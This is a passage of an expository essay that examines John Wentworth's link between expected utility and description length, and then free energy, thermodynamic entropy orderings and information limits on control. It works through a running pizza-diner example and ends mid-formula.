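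A utility function has one target for each value of α. Doubling α changes the diner's target probabilities to 1/21, 4/21 and 16/21, and each unit of utility then corresponds to two bits. All these targets lead to the same choices, so her preferences don't determine how many bits one choice saves over another.

### Does the world come to resemble the target?

The expected code length is a cross-entropy, so it equals the entropy of the world distribution plus that distribution's KL divergence from the target. Wentworth interprets reducing the first term as making the world more predictable, and reducing the second as making it resemble the target. The diner's options show why both aims matter.

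| Option | Expected utility | Expected code length | Entropy | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pineapple for certain | 1 | 1.807 | 0 | 1.807 |
| Even chance of mushroom or onion | 1 | 1.807 | 1 | 0.807 |
| Onion for certain | 2 | 0.807 | 0 | 0.807 |
| The target's own probabilities | 1.429 | 1.379 | 1.379 | 0 |

The pineapple and the gamble are equally good, but the gamble is much closer to the target. The gamble and the certain onion diverge equally from the target, although the onion is worth twice as much. The lottery that matches the target perfectly is worse than the onion. So "make the world look like the target" describes an expected utility maximizer only if all her options have the same entropy.

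Wentworth shows how to do this by adding variables to the description of the world. For example, if an agent can choose whether a coin or a die determines some outcome, we assume that both are always thrown and record both results. The total entropy is then the same whichever one the agent uses. The target is uniform over the added variables, so they don't affect the agent's choices.

For the diner, the description could include a coin that somebody always tosses, whether or not it determines her slice. Every option then has 1 bit of entropy, all of it from the coin, because even in the gamble the coin fixes the slice. Each description is one bit longer, and the divergences become 1.807 for the pineapple and the gamble, and 0.807 for the onion, which is the correct order. The gamble's divergence rises by one bit because its slice depends on the coin, whereas the two are independent in the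 target.

This construction is sound, and Wentworth confirmed a formal version that Edouard Harris worked out in the comments. But it changes what resemblance means, since the world now has to match the target in its coins as well as its pizzas, even though the diner cares only about pizza. Another commenter pointed out that if an agent can bring about any distribution, it will make the best outcome certain, which leaves no tradeoff between predictability and resemblance. Wentworth agreed and added that the divergence still determines which outcome the agent makes certain.

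### Unlimited paperclips

Daniel Kokotajlo raised a problem about utilities with no upper limit. A description can't be shorter than zero bits, so a code must limit how good outcomes can be, yet someone might always prefer more paperclips. Rohin Shah answered that a world with room for more paperclips also takes more bits to describe before anyone has optimized it, so its description can be shortened further.

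Suppose utility equals the number of paperclips, up to a maximum of N, and α is again ln 2. A world with *n* paperclips takes about N + 1 − *n* bits. If N is 10, a world with no paperclips takes 11 bits and a world with 10 takes 1 bit. If N is 1,000, a world with 10 paperclips takes 991 bits. The description length for any fixed number of paperclips grows without limit as N does, but a world with three paperclips always takes two fewer bits than a world with one.

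Wentworth's solution is to keep the differences and drop the common infinite part. The target becomes an improper distribution, one whose weights add up to infinity. Bayesian statisticians sometimes use such distributions as priors. He points out that information theory treats real numbers similarly, since specifying one exactly would take infinitely many bits.

This preserves the ranking of options, but the lengths no longer belong to a code, because Kraft's inequality rules out any decodable code whose lengths have an infinite Kraft sum. The remaining differences in length are just differences in utility in another unit. The weights can add up to infinity even when utility has an upper limit, as they do if every whole number of paperclips has utility 1.

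### A hundred-bit world

The commenter localdeity objected that optimizing may hardly shorten a description. Suppose the world has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, and he hates a random quarter of them and likes the rest. Specifying a state takes 100 bits in general and 99.58 bits if it is one he likes. Satisfying him completely therefore saves less than half a bit, however strongly he prefers the states he likes.

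Wentworth considered this an advantage. Three quarters of all possible worlds would satisfy localdeity, so his wishes are easy to meet and will rarely conflict with anyone else's. Utilities can be rescaled, so they have no natural size, but Wentworth argued that compression gives a sense in which a change is large or small.

But the half bit in this reply measures how much the set of possible states shrinks, not the saving as Wentworth defines it. If all states are equally likely at first, and liked states have utility 1 and hated ones 0, expected utility rises by 1/4. The expected code length then falls by 0.25 bits if α is ln 2, and by 2.5 bits if α is ten times as large. So the size of this fall is as arbitrary as the scale of utility. How much the set shrinks doesn't depend on that scale, but it ignores how bad the hated states are, which matters when he has to take risks.

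localdeity also doubted that the shrinkage measures effort. His example was a wall with ten rows of ten pigeonholes and ten heavy rocks. Filling the top row narrows down the rocks' positions exactly as much as filling the bottom row, but it is harder work. Wentworth replied that work matters because the energy could have served other purposes, so the description should include the rest of the world where it might have been used.

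### Whose probabilities?

The diner may be wrong about the world. Suppose she can choose between two boxes. She knows the right one holds pineapple, and she thinks the left one holds onion with probability 0.9 and mushroom with probability 0.1. By her probabilities, the expected code length is 1.007 bits for the left box and 1.807 bits for the right, so she takes the left. But the cook knows the left box holds mushroom, which has a code length of 2.807 bits, so by the cook's probabilities she has made the worse choice.

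The equivalence holds for either set of probabilities, but it doesn't determine which to use. Wentworth wrote in the comments that the world distribution belongs to an observer, or to a "God's-eye view", and that there need not be an optimizer with its own model. To include one, he would look for a part of the world that determines the choice in a way that keeps descriptions short. Coherence theorems are usually about what an agent should do given its own beliefs. An agent can satisfy them and still make choices that lengthen the description of the world under the observer's probabilities. Wentworth hoped that a good regulator theorem, which connects successful control with having a model, would close this gap.

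### Why Wentworth prefers this basis to Dutch books

In June 2021 Wentworth wrote that he thought expected utility was the right model of goal-directed systems, for reasons unrelated to Dutch books. His main argument began with Flint's account of optimization, which describes physical systems that end up in a small set of states from many different starting points and doesn't mention utility. Wentworth found that a reasonable formalization of this account, in terms of the bits needed to describe the world, was equivalent to maximizing expected utility. He expected the argument to apply to systems produced by evolution, which nobody designed to avoid exploitation.

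Wentworth also objected that Dutch book theorems assume an agent can observe and bet on everything it cares about. He cares about the welfare of strangers in Mumbai but will never find out how they are doing, so a bookmaker could never settle a bet with him on it. A probability model can still include their welfare, and so can a code built from his preferences. He further argued that markets can avoid exploitation without having a single utility function, but he later partly withdrew this claim.

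The argument from Flint is attractive because it doesn't assume preferences. But for the equivalence, Wentworth requires only that the world's description get shorter in some code, which one can choose after seeing what happened. Ice cubes of every shape melt into puddles, and a puddle has a shorter description than an ice cube in a code built for puddles. By this test the ice maximizes expected utility, much as Shah's twitching creature does. The formalization therefore shows that we can describe optimization in terms of utility, but it doesn't distinguish systems we would ordinarily call goal-directed from melting ice.

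The point about Mumbai is correct, but it is not specific to codes, because anyone can define a utility function over things they will never observe. The Dutch book argument needs observable bets because it is meant to show that an incoherent person loses something. Wentworth does not try to show this, so he does not need bets.

### Utility as the logarithm of probability

Ortega and Braun (2009), in *A conversion between utility and information*, had already used the same exponential formula to convert utilities to probabilities, and they also gave axioms that lead to it. The axioms require that the utility of an event be a real number, that more probable events have higher utility, and that utilities add. In their example of additivity, the utility of coffee and a croissant is the utility of coffee plus the utility of a croissant for someone who already has coffee.

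These axioms leave only one possibility. Consider a series of *n* events, each with probability *p* given the ones before it. Together they have probability pⁿ, and by additivity their total utility is *n* times the utility of one. A function that turns powers into multiples in this way, and always increases with probability, has to be a multiple of the logarithm. So

u(A | B) = k log P(A | B), with k > 0.

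Utility is then the negative of ideal code length, up to a choice of unit. Ortega and Braun also showed that an agent's expected utility in a given environment is minus the cross-entropy between the distribution of what actually happens and the agent's distribution, so expected utility falls when the agent predicts the environment badly.

The axiom that ties utility to probability is much stronger than it looks. Ortega and Braun propose that a system's behaviour reveals its preferences, so some histories are more probable because the system finds them more desirable. This is plausible for actions, but Ortega and Braun's distribution also covers observations, so a spectator who is nearly sure that it will rain on the races would count as wanting rain. Wentworth avoids this by keeping the world distribution and the target separate.

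Ortega and Braun's scale also agrees with an ordinary utility function on single outcomes but not on groups of them. Suppose the diner's probabilities for mushroom, pineapple and onion are 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. Onion then has a utility of −0.81 bits, while "pineapple or onion", with a probability of 6/7, has a higher utility of −0.22 bits. But in expected utility theory, learning that she will get one of the two can't be better than learning that she will get onion, her favourite.

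### When choosing has a cost

In later work Ortega and Braun used these ideas for agents that can't afford to find the best option. An antelope that considered every escape route would be eaten before it finished. Ortega and Braun (2010), in *An axiomatic formalization of bounded rationality based on a utility-information equivalence*, describe a decision as a change from the probabilities with which an agent would act without deliberating, p₀, to the probabilities with which it finally acts, p. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, derive the cost of this change from axioms like those for utility, with improbable events costing more to bring about. The agent then maximizes

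Σ p(x) u(x) − (1/β) D(p ‖ p₀),

where the divergence is in natural units and β says how cheap deliberation is. This is a free energy, a quantity that physicists use to trade energy against entropy. The best choice of p is proportional to p₀(x) exp(βu(x)).

Suppose the diner would pick each topping with probability 1/3 without deliberating, and β is ln 2, so that each bit of deliberation subtracts one unit of utility. The formula then gives probabilities of 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. These are the same as the earlier target probabilities, but they now describe how she chooses.

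| Choice probabilities for mushroom, pineapple, onion | Expected utility | Cost of deliberation | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1/7, 2/7, 4/7 | 1.429 | 0.206 | 1.222 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 2 | 1.585 | 0.415 |

Always finding the onion would take more deliberation than it is worth. As β grows, the penalty for deliberation shrinks and she gets closer to always choosing the onion, as an ordinary expected utility maximizer would. As β falls to zero, she acts as she would have without deliberating.

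In every row of the table, the net value is 1.222 minus the divergence from the target probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. For this diner, maximizing net value is therefore the same as minimizing divergence from the target, even if the entropy isn't fixed. Wentworth's description of an optimizer as something that makes the world look like a model fits Ortega and Braun's limited agents better than the unlimited ones he had in mind.

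The theory is less convincing as a measure of the effort deliberation takes. Its axioms make that effort depend only on the probabilities before and after. Picking one of three equally likely toppings takes 1.585 bits whether the diner can read the menu or has to taste every slice. A different value of β could assign more effort to tasting overall, but it couldn't make one topping harder to evaluate than another if they were equally likely at first. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) presents the trade-off more generally, as maximizing expected utility under some limit on the processing required.

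Developers of language models use the same formula. They often train a model to give answers that earn high rewards, with a penalty for moving away from a reference model. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) shows that the best distribution is the reference distribution multiplied by an exponential of the reward and rescaled. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof by rewriting the objective as a constant minus a multiple of the divergence from that distribution, as one can for the diner. Developers choose this penalty and don't need to claim that it measures the effort of thinking.

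### Choosing by Bayes's rule

One can also read the formula p₀(x) exp(βu(x)) as Bayes's rule, with p₀ as the prior and the exponential as the likelihood. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) reviews this approach, known as control as inference. The approach introduces an imaginary event, "success", which is more probable after better outcomes. For the diner, suppose success has probability 1/4 after mushroom, 1/2 after pineapple and 1 after onion. If she starts with equal probabilities for the three toppings and conditions on success, she gets 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7 again. In practice, this lets planning programs use the many algorithms that statisticians have developed for inference.

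This reading fails when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose the diner is choosing between pineapple for certain and an even chance of mushroom or onion, and the two options have the same expected utility. The pineapple succeeds with probability 1/2, and the gamble succeeds with probability ½ × ¼ + ½ × 1 = 5/8. Conditioning on success therefore gives the gamble a probability of 5/9. If α is ten times as large, that probability exceeds 99%. At the original α, conditioning also raises the probability that the gamble yields onion from 1/2 to 4/5, as if the diner's preferences could affect the outcome of the gamble.

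*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that exact inference produces this kind of risk-seeking behaviour. According to Levine, a form of reinforcement learning that also rewards varied behaviour is equivalent to exact inference only when actions have predictable effects; otherwise it corresponds to an approximate, variational form of inference. Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024), in *What type of inference is planning?*, argue that planning is a distinct type of inference, with its own weighting of the entropy terms, and that the types researchers had used before work well only when chance has little influence. *MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (2026) instead treats the whole policy as the unknown and uses its expected return as the logarithm of its weight, so the pineapple and the gamble get equal weights.

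This last repair works because it builds expected utility into the calculation from the start. Bayes's rule alone would rank the options by the average of exp(αu), which is a different rule for choosing under risk. So control as inference can't justify maximizing expected utility. The economics survey describes it, more modestly, as a mathematical language that shows connections between methods.

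In *Notes on the Reward Representation of Posterior Updates*, Ortega (2026) examines when such a choice is literally a Bayesian update, in which the agent conditions on a real variable within a single probability model. Suppose a waiter brings a covered slice, equally likely to be any of the three, and rings a bell with probability 1/4 if it is mushroom, 1/2 if it is pineapple and 1 if it is onion. When the bell rings, the diner's probabilities become 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. When it doesn't ring, they have to become 3/5, 2/5 and 0, because the two cases must average to her prior. An agent that shifts towards onion in every case isn't conditioning on evidence, even if its formula looks like Bayes' rule.

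Ortega contrasts his account with Savage's, in which agents can have any utilities, whatever they believe. In the literal case, utilities have to match the evidence, and the update reveals only the differences between them. Utilities of 10, 11 and 12 would fit the bell as well as 0, 1 and 2, and the starting level can vary between contexts. He also derives what he calls a coherence constraint. If each state of information has one value, regardless of the order in which the agent learned things, then the rewards for different orders have to be consistent with each other. This is perhaps the nearest thing in the recent literature to a purely information-theoretic coherence condition on values. However, Ortega assumes that values don't depend on order, and doesn't argue that an agent whose values do depend on it will lose anything.

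### Active inference

Wentworth ended his post by guessing that the neuroscientist Karl Friston had probably "already said all this". Friston's theory of active inference treats perception and action as two ways of reducing the mismatch between an agent's model and what it senses. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) describes an agent's preferred outcomes as prior beliefs, so that the agent plans as if it expected to get what it wants. A commenter on Wentworth's post compared the formulas and confirmed his guess. The quantity called extrinsic value in Friston's theory is minus the expected code length, and Friston often builds the preferred distribution from a utility function as Wentworth does.

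Friston's agents don't maximize extrinsic value alone, though. They choose plans with low expected free energy, which Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, define as

risk + ambiguity − novelty.

Risk is the KL divergence of the states a plan leads to from the preferred states. Ambiguity is how uncertain the agent's observations will be given the state, and novelty is how much the agent expects to learn about how the world works. If the diner can see which slice she gets and has nothing more to learn, only risk remains. If her preferred probabilities are 1/7 for mushroom, 4/7 for onion and 2/7 for the other slice, a certain onion and an even chance of onion or mushroom both have a risk of 0.807 bits. She would therefore be indifferent between them, even though she likes onion best and mushroom least.

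This happens because the gamble's entropy lowers its risk. In the version of the formula that the commenter quoted, the same reduction appears as information gain, since seeing the slice resolves one bit of uncertainty. Doubling α breaks the tie, giving the onion a risk of 0.392 and the gamble a risk of 1.392. So the scale of utility can change what an active inference agent does, although it makes no difference to an expected utility maximizer.

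Supporters consider the interest in information an advantage. Nuijten and colleagues test their method on a T-shaped maze with a reward in one of two arms and a cue elsewhere that shows which one. Their agent looks for the cue before choosing an arm. But an expected utility maximizer that can plan to act on the cue also has a reason to visit it, because seeing it raises the chance of picking the right arm from 1/2 to 1. The maximizer values the information because it can use it, whereas the diner's coin toss is credited for information she can't use.

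Earlier versions of active inference usually needed special procedures to search for good plans. Nuijten and colleagues show that an agent can find them by minimizing a single free energy, as it does in perception, if its model includes certain extra priors. One of these priors weights each plan by the exponential of the entropy of the states it leads to. This prior adds the gamble's extra bit, and without it the risk term would become Wentworth's expected code length. The result unifies the theory mathematically, but the priors were chosen because they produce expected free energy, so they don't explain why an agent ought to minimize it.

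Critics have also questioned using one model for both beliefs and preferences. *On the Relationship Between Active Inference and Control as Inference* (2020) argues that active inference mixes value into an otherwise accurate model of the world, while control as inference uses the imaginary success event to keep goals separate. The diner may expect the cook to serve mushroom and still want onion, and a model that represents what she wants as what she expects has trouble describing her disappointment.

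Leon Lang, who reviewed Wentworth's post, asked why, if people act to make their predictions come true, they don't sit in a dark room, where everything is easy to predict. He suggested that they might start by predicting a desirable world and then change the real one to match, though he wasn't sure he believed it. Wentworth's terms allow a simpler answer: a dark room has low entropy, but it has a very long description in a code built from the preferences of someone who wants dinner and company.

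### A translation without a loss

A coherence argument has four parts: choices, a measure of loss, a dominance condition, and a structure derived from them. Wentworth's equivalence includes the choices and suggests bits as the measure of loss, although the number of bits depends on α. It has no dominance condition that an agent could fail to meet, and it starts from a utility function, which is the structure a coherence theorem would derive.

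Coherence arguments are meant to persuade people who don't already have a utility function, and the equivalence gives such people no reason to want one. The diner whose preferences ran in a circle has no utility function, so the formula can't produce a target distribution for her. A code that matched her preferences would need a shorter codeword for onion than for pineapple, a shorter one for pineapple than for mushroom, and a shorter one for mushroom than for onion. No such code exists, but the lack of one does her no harm. The example of the cook and his penny was needed to show that her preferences could lose her money. The woman who has no preference between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album also has no target distribution.

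The equivalence doesn't justify taking averages either. Suppose another diner has the same utilities for the three toppings but always picks the option with the best worst case. She prefers a certain pineapple to a gamble with a 90% chance of onion and a 10% chance of mushroom. Her rule translates into code lengths just as easily, because she minimizes the longest codeword she might need, which is 1.807 bits for the pineapple and 2.807 bits for the gamble. The gamble has the shorter average length, 1.007 bits. A clerk sending thousands of telegrams has a good reason to care about the average, because it determines his total, but someone choosing a single slice of pizza would need a different reason.

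## Could free energy replace money as the measure of loss?

The bits in Wentworth's equivalence have no fixed worth to the diner, because changing α rescales them. Pennies have a steadier worth, but they exist only where people have agreed to use them. Wentworth suggested replacing them with negentropy, the amount by which a system's entropy falls short of its maximum. A system with negentropy can do work with the help of a heat bath, a large body at a steady temperature. The work available in this way is free energy in the physicist's original sense, and it is measured in joules.

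### Recognizing a resource

In 2022 Wentworth described what he called the measuring stick problem. The pizza pump assumes that more money is better, other things being equal, and that amounts of money add up. More advanced coherence theorems drop many of the pump's assumptions, but he thought they all still need something that works like money.

A resource of this kind also answers Shah's objection about the twitching creature. Someone who pays to swap toppings until she has the one she started with might have a utility function over her history of swaps, but if she wants more money, she can't have one over toppings. Wentworth could then define an agent as preferring X to Y if it spends resources to get from Y to X.

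The difficulty is recognizing the resource. Wentworth asks what program he could run on a simulation of a world with strange physics to find everything that counts as a resource. If the program used only the physics, coherence theorems could help determine which physical systems contain agents. He expects the resources to be things like energy, which are useful for a very wide range of goals, but he calls this argument intuitive, not mathematical.

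One reader objected that a measuring stick requires utility to rise in proportion to the resource, while most people get less from each extra unit. Another replied that the resource only has to be exchangeable for other things, and that having more of it must never be worse. Those conditions are enough for a money pump, since a diner with the same slice and fewer pennies is worse off even if her pennies weren't equally valuable. But they don't let us measure how strongly she prefers onion to mushroom, because she might pay more for the same swap if she were richer.

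Another reader noted that a resource in an enemy's hands makes you worse off. The definition may therefore have to refer to resources under your control, which would make it circular, because we were supposed to identify "you" from the physics. Wentworth replied that he expected a solution to come from studying how systems influence distant parts of the world.

Wentworth later said that his toy coherence theorem with Lorell doesn't need a resource such as money or free energy, only a notion of space and time. He is right, because the theorem measures loss by the value of the final state. But anyone applying the theorem still has to specify which aspects of the final state can have value. Fixing a resource in advance would have limited that choice.

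### The price of a bit

Take a box that contains a single gas particle and sits in a heat bath at temperature T. The box can store one bit, with the particle in the left half for 0 and in the right half for 1. If its owner knows that the particle is on the left, she can put a movable wall in the middle and let the particle slowly push it to the right-hand end. A one-particle gas in a volume v has pressure kT/v, where k is Boltzmann's constant, so the work she gets is

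W = ∫ (kT/v) dv, from V/2 to V, = kT ln 2.

At 300 K, the temperature of a warm room, this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The bath supplies the energy, and afterwards the particle may be anywhere in the box. To store a 0 again, she has to push the wall back, which takes at least as much work. Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing an unknown bit takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, whatever the memory is made of.

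In Leo Szilard's 1929 engine, an operator measures the unknown position of a particle in a box and uses the result to extract work. *Analogy between gambling and measurement-based work extraction* (Vinkler, Permuter and Merhav, 2014) analyses a version with an unreliable instrument. Suppose the operator divides the box in half with a wall, and the instrument reports the correct side 90% of the time. She can't safely move the wall all the way, because a wrong report would have her compressing the particle into zero volume. Her best plan is to move the wall until the reported side has 90% of the volume, and then remove it. She gains kT ln(0.9/0.5), or 2.4 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature, when the report is correct and loses 6.7 × 10⁻²¹ joules when it is wrong. Her average gain is 1.5 × 10⁻²¹ joules, equivalent to 0.531 bits, which is the mutual information between the report and the particle's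 position.

These are Kelly's formulas with different names. The operator divides a box as the gambler divides her capital, the report corresponds to the private wire, and work divided by kT corresponds to the logarithm of capital. Without a report, the operator can't expect a gain, just as a gambler without a wire can't at fair odds. For the operator, this is the second law of thermodynamics. False beliefs also reduce her gain by the same amount as they reduce the gambler's. If the operator thinks the instrument is 99% reliable, she moves the wall too far and loses a KL divergence of 0.208 bits per cycle, so she gains only 0.323.

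The engine improves on the race in one respect, because the operator's joules add up from one cycle to the next, whereas Kelly's gambler needed a reason to care about the logarithm of her wealth. The operator still needs a reason to maximize the average, since an operator who only wanted to avoid losses would leave the wall in the middle. Incoherent credences don't show up here either, because the two parts of the box always add up to the whole box.

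Vinkler and colleagues leave out the energy needed to erase the instrument's memory, which amounts to assuming that the memory never fills up. Each report occupies one bit, and erasing that bit takes at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, nearly twice the average gain. The engine therefore produces a net gain only while it has blank memory left to fill.

### A pump that runs on blank memory

Blank memory can therefore take the place of pennies. Suppose the diner with circular preferences carries blank cells, each a one-particle box with the particle known to be on the left. For each swap, the cook takes one blank cell and returns it scrambled, with the particle equally likely to be on either side. The diner swaps mushroom for pineapple, pineapple for onion, and onion for mushroom, and ends up with her original slice and three scrambled cells. The cook has gained up to 8.6 × 10⁻²¹ joules of work, and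 the diner would need at least that much work to make the cells blank again.

This example has choices, a measure of loss and a dominated outcome, since she could have kept both the slice and the blank cells. To get a conclusion about structure as well, suppose that for any two toppings X and Y there is a number of cells p(X, Y) that she will pay to swap X for Y, and that she will swap back if she receives the same number. If the prices around some loop add up to more than zero, the cook can take her round it at a profit. If they add up to less than zero, he takes her round in the opposite direction. She is safe only if the prices around every loop add up to zero. In that case let u(X) be the price of swapping mushroom for X. The loop from mushroom to X to Y and back to mushroom then gives

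p(X, Y) = u(Y) − u(X).

Her prices come from a utility function whose unit is one blank cell.

So free energy can meet all four parts of the standard, but only in the way that money does, and the same proof would work with pennies. The proof assumes that the agent has a definite price for every swap, which is the completeness assumption that Thornley disputes. It also assumes that she prefers blank cells to scrambled ones, but she has little reason to care at this scale, since a slice of pizza supplies about a million joules.

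Physics alone also doesn't force the cook to lose free energy as she cycles through the toppings. Updating a record of her current topping loses no information, because each new entry reveals the previous one. Landauer's bound therefore sets no minimum on the energy dissipated, and a frictionless machine could repeat the cycle forever without using any free energy. Real machines lose energy to friction, but they do so whether or not they move in a cycle.

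Wentworth's definition of preference also works badly with free energy. A cup of hot tea loses free energy as it cools, so by that definition it prefers to be cold. This preference is consistent, because tea left alone never heats up again. One commenter proposed that a system is coherent relative to you if you can't extract resources such as energy or negentropy from it. A stone at room temperature passes this test. Both the definition and the test need another criterion to distinguish an agent from a stone or a cup of tea.

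### An engine made of coins

In *Generalized Heat Engine*, Wentworth rebuilt the theory of engines without physics. Suppose there are 100,000 "cold" coins, each showing heads with probability 0.1, and 100,000 "hot" coins, each with probability 0.2. A designer wants a machine that makes some of the coins almost certain to show heads. She has to choose its operations without looking at the coins, every operation has to be reversible, and the total number of heads can't change. Heads correspond to energy, and the almost certain heads correspond to work.

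Making some coins certain is a compression problem, because the other coins must then hold all the information from the full set for the operation to be reversible. The hot pool contains 0.722 bits per coin, so compressing it fully into 72,200 coins would free the remaining 27,800. But fully compressed coins show heads half the time, so this would take 36,100 heads, and the pool has only about 20,000. Wentworth argued that no other method works, since the pool already has as much entropy as its number of heads allows. A single pool therefore yields no work, just as an engine can't run on a single heat bath.

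The designer can succeed by using both pools together. The pools contain about 119,100 bits, whereas 200,000 coins with 30,000 heads could hold about 122,000. The shortfall of 2,900 bits is enough to produce just over 1,000 certain heads. Each certain head uses about 2.7 of those bits, because heads are scarce.

This suggests that one might look for a resource in a world with strange physics by measuring how far entropy falls below the highest value compatible with whatever that world conserves. Measuring the shortfall from one bit per coin would not work, because the hot pool alone is 27,800 bits short and none of that shortfall can do work. Someone who knew the reversible operations and the conserved quantities could calculate the useful shortfall without mentioning agents. However, Wentworth chose coins certain to be heads as the product, and nothing about the coins themselves makes heads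 a better product than tails.

The calculation needs the probabilities of a designer who can't look at the coins. Someone who had seen every coin could design a machine that collected all 30,000 heads in one place, and a scrambled cell can still yield kT ln 2 of work to anyone who knows where the particle is. A loss of negentropy is therefore relative to somebody's probabilities, so it can't show a sceptic that beliefs should be probabilities in the first place. Losing money doesn't raise this problem, because it is a loss whatever probabilities anyone holds.

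Negentropy isn't always additive, either. Suppose someone scrambles two cells but keeps their particles on opposite sides. Each cell alone has no negentropy, but the pair has 1 bit. *Foundations of entropy in complex systems* (2026) notes that correlated systems may follow the usual rules for adding entropies only approximately, when they are large, or may need a different description.

### Entropy from an ordering of states

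Classical thermodynamics has a version of entropy that doesn't involve probabilities. Lieb and Yngvason, in *The Mathematical Structure of the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, start from an ordering of states. A state Y is adiabatically accessible from X if some device and a weight can be used to change X into Y, with the device returning to its initial state and the weight free to end higher or lower. The process can be violent, and the device can include a clever scientist. If hydrogen in a cylinder suddenly expands against a loose piston, the new state is accessible from the old one. The old state isn't accessible from the new one, because pushing the piston back leaves the gas with more energy than it had at first.

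They state six axioms for this ordering:

- Every state is accessible from itself.
- If Y is accessible from X, and Z from Y, then Z is accessible from X.
- Two possible changes are still possible when the systems stand side by side.
- A change that is possible for one amount of matter is possible for any other amount.
- Dividing a system and recombining it makes no difference.
- A change that is possible with the help of arbitrarily small specks of dust is possible without them.

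They also need the comparison hypothesis, which is that for any two states in the relevant collection, at least one is accessible from the other. Then there is an entropy function S such that state Y is accessible from state X exactly when Y's entropy is at least as high as X's. The entropies of separate systems add up, and S is unique apart from the choice of unit and zero point.

The construction closely resembles the one for von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. By convention, a kilogram of water at 20 °C has entropy 0 and a kilogram at 80 °C has entropy 1. The entropy of any state in between is the largest share of hot water that one can use, with cold water making up the rest, to produce a kilogram in that state. Half a kilogram of each can become a kilogram at 48.6 °C, which therefore has entropy 1/2. Mixing them directly gives 50 °C, but an ideal engine running between them brings both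 to 48.6 °C and uses the difference in energy, about 5,800 joules, to raise the weight. The amount of hot water plays the same role as the chance of onion that fixed the diner's utility for pineapple. Lieb and Yngvason note that their result is very similar to one that Israel Herstein and John Milnor proved in a 1953 paper about utility.

De Miguel, Mehta and colleagues (2001), in *Utility and entropy*, wrote of an "astonishing similarity" between the two subjects. Candeal, de Miguel and colleagues (2004) compared the definitions in *Representations of ordered semigroups and the Physical concept of Entropy*. The definitions differ only in what the ordering means. A utility function gives Y at least as high a number as X exactly when the consumer likes Y at least as much, and an entropy function does so exactly when a transition from X to Y is possible.

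Theorems about one therefore carry over to the other, including theorems about when no suitable number exists. Suppose a woman ranks baskets of fruit by the number of oranges and uses the number of apples only to break ties. She prefers a basket with one orange and two apples to a basket with one orange and one apple. However small the difference in value between these baskets, an additive measure would have to make some number *n* of the better ones worth more than *n* + 1 of the worse ones. But *n* + 1 of the worse baskets always contain more oranges, so she prefers those. Candeal and colleagues give a theorem that an additive measure exists exactly when this kind of failure never happens, provided that adding anything is always an improvement. So Wentworth's measuring stick can't exist for an agent that ranks one good above any amount of another.

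Fritz's *Resource convertibility and ordered commutative monoids* (2015) drops the assumption of a single number. It defines resources only by how they combine and which ones can be converted into which others, so a substance like lead, useful in batteries but toxic, needs no fixed value. In general, several measures are required. Five molecules of hydrogen and two of oxygen contain enough hydrogen atoms for five molecules of water but enough oxygen atoms for only four, so four is the most that can be made. Fritz proves a general formula for conversion rates that takes the smallest limit in the same way, and gives conditions under which every resource has an essentially unique price. This is probably the closest work to the program Wentworth asked for, but someone still has to specify which conversions are possible and what counts as one object.

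Thermodynamics usually needs several measures too. According to *Order-theoretic models for decision-making* (2024), which changes are possible depends on entropy and a list of quantities that must stay the same. For example, 11 grams of water and 18 grams of oxygen aren't comparable, much like the Fabergé egg and the wedding album. For simple systems, Lieb and Yngvason derive the comparison hypothesis from further axioms about matter and thermal contact. Their whole theory uses fifteen axioms, as Uffink notes in *Bluff your way in the second law of thermodynamics*. Nobody has a similar derivation of completeness for preferences. Lieb and Yngvason's theory also assumes that any amount of matter can be scaled up or down. This makes it unsuitable for single atoms, so it doesn't cover Szilard's one-particle engine.

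More basically, the ordering describes which changes are possible, and it need not match anyone's preferences. Someone making tea would rather keep the half kilogram at 80 °C than let an engine turn everything into lukewarm water. If the accessibility of states turned out not to be transitive, physicists would have to revise a law of nature, but no one would have made a bad choice. The diner's intransitive preferences break no such law. The theorem has no loss and no dominance condition, so it is a representation theorem, like Savage's.

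*Thermal Macroeconomics* (2024) tries to reintroduce value by applying the same axioms to economies. It proposes interpreting the resulting entropy as an economy's aggregate utility. When several economies are put together, their total entropy can't fall. But one economy's entropy can still fall if another's rises by at least as much, and calling the total "utility" doesn't give the losing economy a reason to take part.

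The physical ordering supports a limited claim about what is worth having. If Y is accessible from X, anyone who controls X can do whatever the owner of Y can do, since she can turn X into Y first. *The Physics and Mathematics of the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, Lieb and Yngvason's original long paper, stresses that a system's high-entropy states are always accessible from its low-entropy ones. Low entropy is therefore at least as useful as high entropy for any goal, provided that she controls the system and loses nothing else in the change, such as the energy of the weight. Part of "more is better" thus follows from physics and need not be assumed. But this only shows that negentropy preserves options. The diner who gave up a blank cell at each swap used those options to get a slice she preferred every time, and the claim doesn't imply that she should have preferred anything else.

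## Which theorems connect control with information without assuming preferences?

Szilard's operator used a report about a gas particle to extract work, and the amount of information in the report limited how much work she could extract on average. A similar limit applies to anything that observes a system and then acts on it. Success here means lowering the system's entropy, so we don't have to specify which final state is preferred.

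### What a look is worth

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), compare controllers that observe a system before acting with controllers that act blind. Suppose a stable door is equally likely to be open or closed, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. A groom can either leave it alone or push it, which closes an open door and opens a closed one. If he is blindfolded, the door is still equally likely to be open or closed afterwards, whatever he does. If he looks first and pushes only when the door is open, it always ends up closed. His action then reveals the door's initial state, so the action and the initial state share 1 bit of mutual information, and the door's entropy falls by 1 bit.

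Now add a spring that closes the gate whenever he releases a catch. A blindfolded groom can release the catch every time and remove the whole bit of uncertainty without observing anything. The theorem has to allow for this. Let X be the initial state, X′ the final state and A the controller's action. Then

H(X) − H(X′) ≤ B + I(X; A),

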